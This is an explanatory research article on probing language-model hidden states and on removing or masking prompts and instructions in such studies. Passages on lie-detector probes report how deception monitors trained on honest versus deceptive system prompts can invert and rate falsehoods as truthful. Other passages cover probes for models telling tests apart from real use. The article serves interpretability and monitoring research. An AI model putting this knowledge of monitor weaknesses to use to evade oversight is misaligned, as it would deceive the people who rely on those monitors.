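# Does a language model's internal representation of a text reflect the text or the prompt around it? Removing prompts and instructions in probing studies

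## Hidden states, probes and the parts of a prompt

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers often train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression that predicts a label from the numbers alone. In essay scoring, for example, a researcher gives a model an assignment, a student's essay and an instruction to score the essay. The researcher then saves the numbers the model computes, ignores the model's written reply, and fits a probe that predicts the grade human raters gave.

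Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, ran this experiment on eight sets of essays, each answering a different assignment. They trained probes on seven sets and tested on the eighth. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, agreement with the human raters averaged 0.652 on quadratic weighted kappa. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The model's activations do predict grades, but the figure is somewhat inflated because they fitted 1,024 probes to different parts of the model and reported whichever did best on the test essays.

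Chi and colleagues concluded that the model already encodes essay quality. They may be right, but their model had also processed the assignment and a request to evaluate the essay, and either could have contributed to the probe's success. The obvious check is to remove the assignment or the request and see whether the probe still works. Interpreting the result requires knowing what a probe measures and exactly what the researcher removed.

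### Hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7b). The vectors then pass through a series of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b), each of which updates every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, so a 500-token input to Llama-2-7b yields 16,000 hidden states.

In a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it is

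h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each position separately. So any information about the assignment in the hidden state at an essay's tenth word must have come through attention, and the same word in the same essay can have a different hidden state after a different assignment. Order also matters, because a causal mask stops each token from attending to later tokens.

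Some researchers probe a component of this sum instead of the whole vector. Chi and colleagues probed the outputs of single attention heads at the last token of the input. These heads work in parallel inside the attention step.

### What a linear probe can show

For a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. The probe gives the label a probability of 0.5 when w·h + b is 0 and about 0.88 when it is 2. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and does not change the language model. To predict a grade, the researcher drops the sigmoid and uses w·h + b as the prediction. Chi and colleagues did this with ridge regression,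 which penalises large weights.

The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might work out the label itself from raw information in the hidden state, and we would then learn little about the model from its success. In the essay experiment, the simple probe also performed better than a small neural network, which reached only 0.587 on the same model.

A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the label can be read out of the hidden states. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that even this modest claim has a definite meaning only when the model, the location in it, the feature and the dataset are specified. The dataset needs particular attention in prompt ablation because removing the prompt changes the input. A result for essays inside a scoring prompt may not hold for the same essays on their own.

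A probe's accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the label becomes readable) from its use (later computation depends on it), and only an intervention on the hidden state can establish use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output the wrong one.

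A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence of how the model organises information. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) built a simulation in which a network with random weights transformed two hidden variables. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing. Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with baselines such as control tasks, which use random labels. A probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot recover.

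### The parts of a prompt

A chat model rarely receives an essay and nothing else. A full input to the essay scorer might contain the following.

| Part | In the essay example |
|---|---|
| Start token | A special marker at the head of every input |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Task prompt | The assignment: "Should schools ban phones? Argue your case." |
| Instruction | "Score this essay from 1 to 6." |
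| Text | The essay itself |
| Answer cue | "Score:", or just the markers that open the model's reply |

A chat template, a fixed set of markers for who is speaking, joins these parts. Their order varies, and many inputs lack some of them. Chi and colleagues, for example, put their instruction after the essay. Some models have no slot for a system prompt. One is Google's Gemma 2, so Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, had to move that material into the user's message.

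Even the chat template can affect how well a probe works. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on bare true and false statements and then applied it to chat answers. It scored 0.628 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on the same statements inside a chat template scored 0.899. The template may not explain the whole difference, because the second probe also used hidden states from a different token.

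Papers use "prompt" and "instruction" in different senses. According to *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), the early literature on GPT-3 treated only the word "llama" as the prompt in "Translate English to French: llama" and called the rest a task description. Most later work calls the whole string the prompt. In essay scoring, "prompt" means the assignment, so "cross-prompt" scoring is scoring across assignments, and the model's instructions need not change. The meaning of "instruction" also varies. In work on lie detection, the two members of an "instruction pair" often differ in their system prompt. Here, "prompt" means everything around the text, "task prompt" means the assignment, and "instruction" means the words that tell the model what to do with the text.

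### Three explanations for a probe's success

If the probe predicts grades well, one explanation is that the hidden states carry information the model derived from the essay itself, such as its range of vocabulary or the order of its argument. On this explanation, they would carry that information whatever text surrounded the essay. Most people mean this when they say that a model represents essay quality.

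A probe may instead be recognising the prompt. If one assignment drew better essays than another, a probe could beat chance by identifying the assignment, without any information about the individual essay. Chi and colleagues prevent this by testing each round on essays that all answer the same unseen assignment. A probe that recognised only the assignment would give all of these essays the same grade, which earns a kappa of zero. If the essays had been split at random, the probe could still have used the assignment to predict grades.

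Many studies, including work on "evaluation awareness", leave open whether a probe responds to a text or to the prompt around it. Evaluation awareness studies examine whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use, usually with a probe that separates benchmark questions from everyday requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote everyday requests in the layout of benchmark questions, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them "evaluation". Rewriting the requests in formal academic language without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone. When Devbunova trained a probe on data in which format no longer correlated with the label, the error fell to 7.2%.

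Noël's evidence on the same topic is more geometric. He kept the task text identical to the byte and wrapped it in pairs of wordings, one announcing a test and the other normal use. For each pair, he computed the direction in the space of hidden states that separated the two. Directions computed from the same pair on different halves of the tasks were practically the same (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means identical). Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, although all the pairs were supposed to express a single concept.

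Finally, a probe at the last token may pick up the answer that the model is preparing, because the model uses the hidden state there to predict the first word of its reply. Some studies separate this answer from the content of the text by probing at different positions. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trains a "fact probe" at the token that names an entity, to test whether the model has retrieved a fact about it, and an "answer probe" at the final token of the question, to test whether the model has finished working out the reply. The content and the coming answer can also lie along different directions. In one model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the signal that a request is harmful peaks in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The two directions are close to perpendicular at every layer (cosine at most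 0.10).

The grade a model gives an essay depends on the essay, so a probe that detects the grade a model is about to give also detects something about the text. Removing the request for a grade tests whether the model computes something like quality without being asked. If the information about the grade disappears, the probe was measuring the model's response to the request.

### Why the difference matters

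The stakes are low for an essay scorer but higher for probes meant to catch a model stating falsehoods. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for such probes consist of the same statement under an honest and a deceptive instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model receives the system prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest", followed by a fixed factual statement. The probe learns to tell which system prompt came before the statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with varying prompts, layers, statements and token choices. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

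Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes capture an intent to deceive. They may be right, but the two halves of the training data differ only in the prompt, so they can't be used to distinguish an intent to deceive from a trace of having processed the word "deceptive".

Von Klinski and colleagues tested how well probes work when the prompt no longer predicts the label. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant, and falsely in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Only the false answers came with a role, so the system prompt alone predicted the label, and most of the eight earlier probes they tried scored between 0.86 and 0.94. When they placed the true and false answers after the same role prompt, the score of a probe trained on honest and deceptive system prompts fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and another's fell from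 0.862 to 0.438.

Those scores are worse than guessing. A probe that had only recognised prompts would have dropped to 0.5, because the prompts no longer differed. To rank falsehoods above truths, a probe must pick up a signal that runs against the truth in the new setting. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect two such signals: whether an answer complies with the instruction, and how much probability the model assigns to it. One probe was trained on true and false answers paired under the same system prompt, and its score barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. An inverted probe deployed as a monitor because of its score under the original prompts would have tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

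### Removing information and removing a request

Suppose now that the label is whether the essay keeps to its assigned topic. Without the assignment, a model or a human rater can only judge this by guessing the assignment from the essay. Deleting "score this essay", however, removes only the request and leaves every fact that bears on the label in the input.

Let y be the label, x the text and c the part of the prompt under study. The part carries information if P(y | x, c) differs from P(y | x), meaning that a perfect judge who already had the text would judge the label differently after seeing c. If the part only makes a request, the two probabilities are equal.

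Existing taxonomies of prompts make a similar distinction. *TELeR* (2023) divides every prompt into a directive and data, Schulhoff and colleagues distinguish the directive from "additional information", and Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPrism*, separate instructions from contextual and reference material. These schemes sort words by their function in the prompt, but a probing study has to sort them by their relation to the label. An essay's assignment, for example, is essential for judging the essay's relevance but nearly useless for judging its spelling. Instructions can also mix a request with part of the marking scheme, as in "score this essay from 1 to 6, and take off a point if it has no conclusion". Deleting that whole sentence removes both.

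If removing a pure request lowers accuracy, the model's processing must have depended on being asked, or at least on having those extra words in the input. If removing the assignment lowers accuracy, the cause is harder to identify, because the model may have lost either facts that the label requires or a cue about what sort of text it was processing.

The essay experiment shows that the effects of removing part of a prompt do not always match the prediction. Chi and colleagues had separate human scores for several traits, including adherence to the assignment, where agreement should fall most when the assignment is removed. It fell only from 0.669 to 0.619, and it fell further, to 0.584, when they removed the instruction and kept the assignment. Removing the assignment lowered agreement much more for organisation, from 0.658 to 0.436, and for conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation),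 from 0.546 to 0.383, even though a rater hardly needs the assignment to judge spelling. The loss of facts in the assignment cannot explain this pattern. The assignment may have worked as a cue, or the numbers may be noisy, since only half of the essay sets have scores for organisation and conventions, and choosing the best head on the test essays makes every figure depend partly on chance.

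## How prompt tokens reach the hidden states of a text

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a prompt such as an essay assignment can affect the essay's hidden states only through attention. How attention is computed therefore determines which hidden states the prompt can change and what happens when a researcher removes it.

### Attention and the causal mask

Each layer has several attention heads. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from every token's hidden state. It then updates the hidden state of the token at position i in four steps.

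1. Take the dot product of token i's query with every token's key, and divide by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one score per token.
2. Add the causal mask, which is 0 for token i and everything before it, and −∞ for everything after it.
3. Apply the softmax: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The results are weights that sum to 1. Because e^(−∞) is 0, later tokens get no weight.
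4. Average the tokens' values using these weights.

The layer combines the averages from all its heads and adds the result to token i's hidden state.

Before the first layer, the vector for the essay's tenth word depends only on the word and, in some models, its position. After the first layer, it depends on the tokens up to and including the tenth word. The second layer uses vectors that contain no information from later tokens, so its output contains none either, and the same is true of every layer above. An instruction placed after the essay therefore cannot change the essay's hidden states at any layer.

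In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran the same judgment tasks with the instruction before the text and again with it after, and probed the average hidden state of the text tokens. When the text came first, those hidden states were the ones the model would have computed with no instruction, so these runs also serve as a no-instruction condition.

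The equality is exact in theory, but it can fail in practice for two reasons. A tokenizer may merge the essay's last full stop with a line break that follows it, which changes the final text token. Rounding can also differ slightly between inputs of different lengths. Any larger difference between the two sets of hidden states points to a bug.

The last token can attend to both the essay and the instruction, whichever comes first. Chi and colleagues put their instruction after the essay and probed the last token, so removing the instruction could change their results. If they had probed the essay's own tokens, removing the instruction could not have changed the results.

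Putting the essay before the assignment is also a problem when the label depends on the assignment. The essay's hidden states cannot encode whether the essay follows an assignment that comes later, so a probe for relevance would have to work from the essay alone, as if the researcher had deleted the assignment.

Encoders such as BERT, an older type of model, have no causal mask. Their tokens attend in both directions, so an instruction changes the text's hidden states whether it comes before or after the text. Some recent models also use bidirectional attention. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, had to treat one model separately because its backbone works this way. The researchers blocked attention between that model's image and language tokens in both directions.

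### What a preceding prompt does to one head

When the prompt comes first, its effect on a single head has a simple form. Take one essay token and write e_j for e raised to its score for token j. Let E_P be the sum of e_j over the prompt tokens, and E_T the sum over the text tokens up to and including the current one. The share of attention that falls on the prompt is

a = E_P / (E_P + E_T)

Let m_P be the weighted average of the prompt tokens' values, with weights e_j / E_P, and m_T the same average for the text tokens, with weights e_j / E_T. The head's output is then

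output = a·m_P + (1 − a)·m_T

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this identity for prefix tuning, which adapts a model by training a few artificial vectors placed ahead of the input. The algebra is the same for ordinary words.

If the researcher deletes the prompt, E_P becomes 0 and the output is m_T, without the shift of a(m_P − m_T) that the prompt caused. Suppose a = 0.3, m_P = (2, 0) and m_T = (0, 1). With the prompt, the output is 0.3 × (2, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.7). Without it, the output is (0, 1).

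Here the prompt added 0.6 to the first coordinate and diluted the text's contribution to the second from 1 to 0.7. The dilution doesn't depend on what the prompt means. Even a prompt whose values averaged to zero would have turned (0, 1) into (0, 0.7), which is one reason to compare a prompt with filler as well as with no prompt.

The effect on a probe's output depends on the probe's weights. A probe that reads only the second coordinate would give 0.7 with the prompt and 1 without it. A probe with weights (1, 2) would give 2 in both cases. So a large change in a hidden state does not by itself show that the model represents the label differently.

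The share of attention that goes to the prompt, a, depends partly on length. If a head gave equal weight to every token it could attend to, a 20-token instruction would get 80% of the attention at the essay's fifth token and 4% at its 480th. Real heads do not spread attention evenly, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that attention patterns moved further from their original form as a trained prefix grew longer. An instruction may therefore affect an essay's opening much more than its end, and an average over a long essay could hide the difference.

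### Why later layers compound the change

In the first layer, deleting the prompt leaves m_T exactly as it was in the formula, because the text tokens have the same vectors whether or not a prompt precedes them. (This assumes that their positions do not matter, which is discussed below.) From the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the text tokens' vectors. The model computes their queries, keys and values from these vectors, so the prompt alters m_T and the attention weights too. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that in deep models a prefix substantially changes the attention pattern, as well as adding a bias to a head's output. Earlier work on shallow transformers had concluded that a prefix could only add the bias.

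In later layers, information from the prompt can also reach a word indirectly. In a two-layer model, the essay's tenth word can attend to the assignment directly in either layer. Even if it never does, the third word can attend to the assignment in the first layer, and the tenth word can then pick up that information by attending to the third word in the second layer.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, put an upper limit on this influence. For a model with L layers, the sensitivity of one token's final hidden state to an earlier token's starting vector is at most

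C^L × (sum over all paths of the product of the attention weights along the path)

Here C is a constant that limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and a path may stay at the same token for some layers. The number of paths grows quickly with depth and with the number of tokens in between. The formula gives only an upper bound, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the prompt's effect on them. But it does show why a small value of a in every head doesn't guarantee a small effect at layer 20.

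### Side effects of deleting the prompt

Deletion also has effects unrelated to the prompt's meaning, the largest of which involve the start token. A head's softmax weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In trained models, this attention usually goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In one head of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the start token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing to the hidden state. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, 78% of heads gave the start token at least 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 46% in the smallest.

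A hypothetical attention head gives 0.6 of its attention to the start token, 0.1 to the instruction and 0.3 to the text. The table shows how these shares change if no other token becomes the sink.

| Input | Start token | Instruction | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Instruction deleted | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |
| Instruction and start token deleted | – | – | 1.00 |

Deleting only the instruction barely changes the text's share, but deleting the start token as well more than triples it. Barbero and colleagues also found that a missing start token was disruptive in Gemma 7B. When they changed one word, "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the other tokens' hidden states without the start token.

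They also trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, on text that always began with a start token. Removing that token raised the models' average prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 1,900. If a probe fails on such a model when the start token is missing, the failure is not evidence about the effect of instructions. In models trained without a fixed start token, whatever token came first served as the sink, and adding or removing a start token made almost no difference.

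When an ordinary word becomes the attention sink, its hidden state becomes less distinctive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the whole vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of tokens develop extreme values in a few coordinates when they come first. The model rescales hidden states before each attention step, and after that rescaling, the hidden states of these tokens are nearly identical regardless of the word. If a researcher deletes everything before an essay, the essay's first word is likely to be affected in this way.

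A few extremely large values in the hidden states can distort a probe that averages over the essay. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a top value of about 2,600 in a Llama-2-7B hidden state whose median magnitude was 0.2. The extreme values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A prompt placed before the essay normally contains both of those tokens, but without a prompt both can fall in the essay.

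The largest value is also nearly constant across inputs, averaging 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Averaging over the essay's tokens therefore makes it contribute about 10.2 to its coordinate in a 250-token essay and 5.1 in a 500-token one. The average now encodes the essay's length, and longer essays often get higher grades. Deleting the prompt could thus make a grade probe more accurate for a reason unrelated to the assignment or the instruction.

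The first remedy is to keep the start token in every condition and leave it out of the average. This may not be enough in a model like Llama-2-7B, where the first full stop also carries extreme values. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the extreme values in Mistral-7B are at the start token if there is one and otherwise at the first full stop, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues list Mistral-7B among the models that have them at both the start token and delimiters. It is safer to find which tokens carry the largest values in the model under study and exclude them in all conditions.

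Some newer models have much weaker sinks, so a researcher can't assume a strong one in every model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which a gate on the attention output cut the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that gating drastically reduced sinks in a 7-billion-parameter model. Gating did not have this effect in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin's own models, which had only about a million parameters, so a gated model may still have a strong sink.

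#### Positions

Deleting a 40-token prompt also moves the essay 40 positions earlier. In models with absolute position embeddings, such as GPT-2, each token's input vector is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, so the same essay enters the first layer as different vectors. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) shifted the position numbers of sentences without adding any words, and GPT-2 and the OPT models became worse at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Keeping a special token at the first position reduced this decline.

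Most later models use rotary position encodings, in which position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Moving the whole input by 40 places should therefore change nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found small deviations from this in Llama-2-7B when it runs in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Most of the error involved the first token, and it disappeared in the more precise float32 format.

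Higher precision does not help when the distance between tokens actually changes. If the researcher keeps the start token and deletes the 40 tokens after it, the essay moves 40 places closer to the start token. With rotary encodings, the researcher can fix this by manually giving the essay the same position numbers it had in the full input. With absolute embeddings, this gives the model the kind of shifted input that Sinha and colleagues found harmful, so matched-length filler is the better choice.

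#### The final token and the chat template

If the instruction comes last, deleting it changes the last token. The probe may then be applied to a colon in one condition and to the essay's final full stop in the other. At the colon the model is about to output a grade, while at the full stop it is about to output another sentence or stop, so the hidden states would differ even if the model had processed the essay identically. Every condition should therefore end in the same token. "Score:" is a poor choice because it is itself a request, and keeping it would undo part of the ablation. The markers that open the model's reply are more neutral.

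Those markers belong to the chat template, which a researcher can accidentally delete entirely along with the prompt. A chat model's later training uses inputs with a template, so a bare essay is unusual input for it, and a change in the probe's accuracy may reflect that. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the template and emptying only the slot under study. Printing the final input shows whether the template has inserted a default system prompt, as some templates do when the researcher supplies none.

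### Cutting attention instead of deleting words

An attention cut blocks chosen tokens from attending to others without changing the input. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout and implement it in the causal mask. To stop token i from attending to token j, they set the mask entry for that pair to −∞ in every head of a layer, so the softmax gives token j a weight of 0. The attention that token j would have received goes to the remaining tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out.

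In the notation above, blocking an essay token from attending to the prompt sets a to 0 and leaves m_T, as deletion does. If the researcher blocks this attention for all essay tokens, in all heads and layers, the essay's hidden states are the same as they would be after deleting the prompt and keeping the original position numbers, so a probe on the essay's tokens receives the same input either way.

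Deleting the instruction removes it for every token, whereas an attention cut can block the essay's tokens from attending to it and leave it available to the last token. Waldis and colleagues tested two cuts, one blocking attention to the instruction from the text tokens and the other blocking it from all later tokens. Comparing the two shows whether the instruction affects the processing of the text or the answer. The fuller cut also removes the information that the answer should be "yes" or "no", so Waldis and colleagues treat the fall in correct answers under that cut as an upper bound on the loss of task information.

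Unlike deletion, a cut preserves the input's length, template and final token, as well as the essay's position. The start token should be exempt from the cut, because blocking it along with the instruction would remove the attention sink. This exemption is safe when the start token comes before the instruction, because the causal mask prevents it from holding information about later tokens. A full stop inside the instruction is harder to handle, because it may be a sink and also hold information about the words before it.

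If a researcher blocks attention to the instruction in only one layer, information about the instruction can still reach the essay tokens through other layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocks several layers at once. Geva and colleagues used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking a window helps locate the layers where information moves, but it does not remove information that reached the essay tokens in earlier layers.

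Information from the instruction can also leak into the essay through tokens between them. Suppose the label "Essay:" follows the instruction. The label attends to the instruction, and the essay attends to the label, so the researcher has to block the label's attention to the instruction as well as the essay's.

A model may also perform worse under a cut simply because the attention pattern is unfamiliar, since during training every token could attend to the ones before it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore recommends control cuts that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads* used a control of this sort to study how models link cultural identities to items such as foods or customs. It blocked attention from the matching identity to the item and, as a control, from a different identity to the same item. If both cuts had the same effect, the effect would not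 be specific to the match.

The method also needs an attention matrix to edit, and some models have few or none. Mamba, for example, processes text through a running state that it updates at each token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes how hard it is to block information from flowing from one chosen token to another in such a model. Hybrid models have a similar problem. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a recent large model, carry information forward in a fixed-size state, so cutting attention in the other 24 would leave most routes open. But those 69 layers still process text from left to right, so placing the instruction after the essay works as well in Kimi K3 as in an ordinary transformer.

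## Choosing what to remove, replace or mask

The assignment and the instruction to score the essay are two parts of the essay scorer's prompt worth testing separately. This gives four inputs: the full prompt, the prompt without the assignment, the prompt without the instruction, and the prompt without either.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the assignment** | Essay only | Essay and instruction |
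| **With the assignment** | Assignment and essay | Assignment, essay and instruction |

If a probe can predict grades from the essay-only input, the model computes something related to quality without an assignment or a request. Comparing the columns shows the effect of the instruction, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the assignment. A study needs all four inputs because each effect may depend on the other part. For example, an instruction to judge whether an essay follows its assignment can have little effect when the assignment is missing. The study should keep the start token, chat template and final token the same in all four inputs to limit the side effects of deletion.

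Many studies cover only the bottom-right cell. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) trained probes on 25 models to predict human scores for 75 answers from an English test. On the longest answers, a probe on each model's best layer explained an average of 77% of the variance in the scores. But every answer appeared inside the same grading prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

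### The grid in the essay experiment

Chi and colleagues tested all four inputs. They put the instruction last, asking the model to evaluate the essay on one trait, such as organisation. With the full input, average agreement with the human raters was similar in all six models they tried, from 0.622 in the smallest (Qwen3-0.6B) to 0.654 in Qwen3-8B. They ran the ablation only on Llama-2-7b-chat. The table shows the average over the eight essay sets and the two sets that differ most from the general pattern.

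| Input | Average | Set 4 | Set 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, essay and instruction | 0.652 | 0.695 | 0.558 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 | 0.641 | 0.383 |
| Assignment and essay | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.354 |
| Essay only | 0.527 | 0.591 | 0.368 |

(The eight separate figures for the essay with the instruction actually average 0.583, not the 0.576 that Chi and colleagues print. The ranking is the same either way.)

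When the input was only the essay, agreement was about four-fifths of what it was with the full input. So most of what the probe recovers does not depend on the assignment or on a request to evaluate. Some of it may not be a judgment of quality, though, since a probe could reach some agreement by tracking the essay's length.

Adding the assignment raised agreement by about 0.07 with the instruction, but by only 0.014 without it. In sets 4 and 7, adding the assignment without the instruction slightly lowered agreement. One possible explanation is that the model compares the essay with the assignment mainly when the input includes an instruction to evaluate the essay.

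Chi and colleagues conclude that the instruction matters more than the assignment, but the position of the probe could also explain their result. Removing the instruction moved the probe to the end of the essay, while removing the assignment left it at the same token.

### Replacing the instruction instead of deleting it

Deleting an instruction removes its meaning, but it also shortens the input and leaves the model without a request. Other changes to the input can separate these effects.

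| Change | Example | What a comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | "River seven softly brick under chair" | Whether the instruction's meaning matters, or only the presence of extra words |
| Unrelated sentence | "The soup needs another ten minutes." | Whether a fluent sentence of any kind has the same effect |
| Unrelated instruction | "Name the language of this text." | Whether this particular task matters, or any task would do |
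| Paraphrase | "Give this essay a mark out of 6." | Whether the result depends on the exact wording |
| Instruction after the essay | The same words, moved | Whether the instruction affects the essay's own hidden states |
| Instruction left out of the average | The same input | Whether the probe relies on the instruction's own hidden states |

The random words should match the original in length, because length alone can change hidden states considerably. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured this with few-shot prompts, which put solved examples before the real question and were five to eight times longer than the question alone. For 12 models, Ovcharov compared the hidden state just before the answer with and without the examples, then replaced the examples with random text of the same length. The size of the shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between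 the two hidden states.

The solved examples shifted the hidden state by similar amounts in Llama 3.3 70B (0.319) and Falcon3 7B (0.327). Random text produced a shift of 0.252 in the Llama model and only 0.103 in the Falcon model. A study that compared only "examples" with "no examples" would have treated the two models as alike, although most of the shift in one of them had little to do with what the examples said. Across the 12 models, the shift from random text was between 11% and 79% of the shift from real examples. (Ovcharov's abstract puts the range at 40–79%, but only three of the models in the paper's table reach 40%.)

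As Ovcharov points out, random text also differs from real examples in its vocabulary and lack of syntax, so it does not isolate length perfectly. Shuffling the words of the original prompt would keep its vocabulary, but a shuffled essay instruction would still include "score" and "essay", which might be enough to suggest the task.

Random words can also improve a model's performance. In *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023), prompts made of randomly chosen words beat a human baseline by about 10%, and making the random text relevant to the task added less than 1%. Researchers should therefore use several random strings and report how much the results vary between them, since any one string may help or hurt by chance.

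*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) shows why deletion alone can mislead. The study used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and gave models as large as GPT-3 a few labelled examples. Some prompt templates asked the right question, some asked a different one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes. The rest put the two sentences side by side with no added words.

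The models learned as quickly with the irrelevant sentence about fish flakes as with a proper instruction, and far more slowly with no added words. If Webson and Pavlick had compared the proper instruction only with no added words, they would have attributed the faster learning to the instruction's meaning. They measured the models' answers and trained no probes, and their models are old, but the same mistake is possible in a probing study.

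Choosing an unrelated instruction takes some care, because many tasks overlap with the label. "Count the spelling mistakes" is a different task from "score this essay", but counting mistakes also produces information about the grade. Asking the model to name the essay's language overlaps much less.

### Rewording or moving the instruction

If a probe depends on what the instruction means, a paraphrase should give nearly the same result as the original. Noël found that his directions for "this is a test" changed a lot with the wording. To see how this could affect a study's conclusions, he scored four models of different sizes from one family with 36 pairs of wordings. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, so a researcher using one pair could have concluded either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware.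 Adding wordings made the comparison more reliable, but adding test items barely helped. Most studies use one wording, while a reliable comparison takes about nine under Noël's more favourable assumptions.

Wording seems to matter less in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026). The researchers fitted a transformation that turns a text's hidden states under one prompt into its hidden states under another. They used a paraphrase of the second prompt for fitting and the original wording for testing. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the transformation worked almost as well as one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, a model that also processes images, it worked this well mainly in the deeper layers.

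The two results may be compatible. Noël's different ways of announcing a test or ordinary use may have differed in meaning as well as phrasing, whereas a close paraphrase keeps the same meaning. Either way, a study that uses a single instruction cannot show whether its result would hold if the instruction were reworded.

Another test is to move the instruction after the essay, so that in a causal model the essay's tokens cannot attend to it. If a probe on the essay's tokens does worse in this order, the instruction must have been changing those tokens' representations. If a probe at the last token does equally well in both orders, it does not depend on that change.

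An instruction placed after the text can still determine which parts of the text the model uses. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, gave models a customer's message followed by a question about what the customer either felt or needed. They measured how much attention each word of the message received from the position just before the answer. The two questions produced almost the same attention pattern in the first half of the layers. The patterns diverged at a point between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. A probe at the last token could therefore give different results for the two questions even though the message's hidden states were identical.

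### Relevant, unrelated and random prompts compared

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) combined several of these changes. They expected a prompt that fits the task to make the label easier for a probe to recover, and an irrelevant prompt to have no effect or make the label harder to recover.

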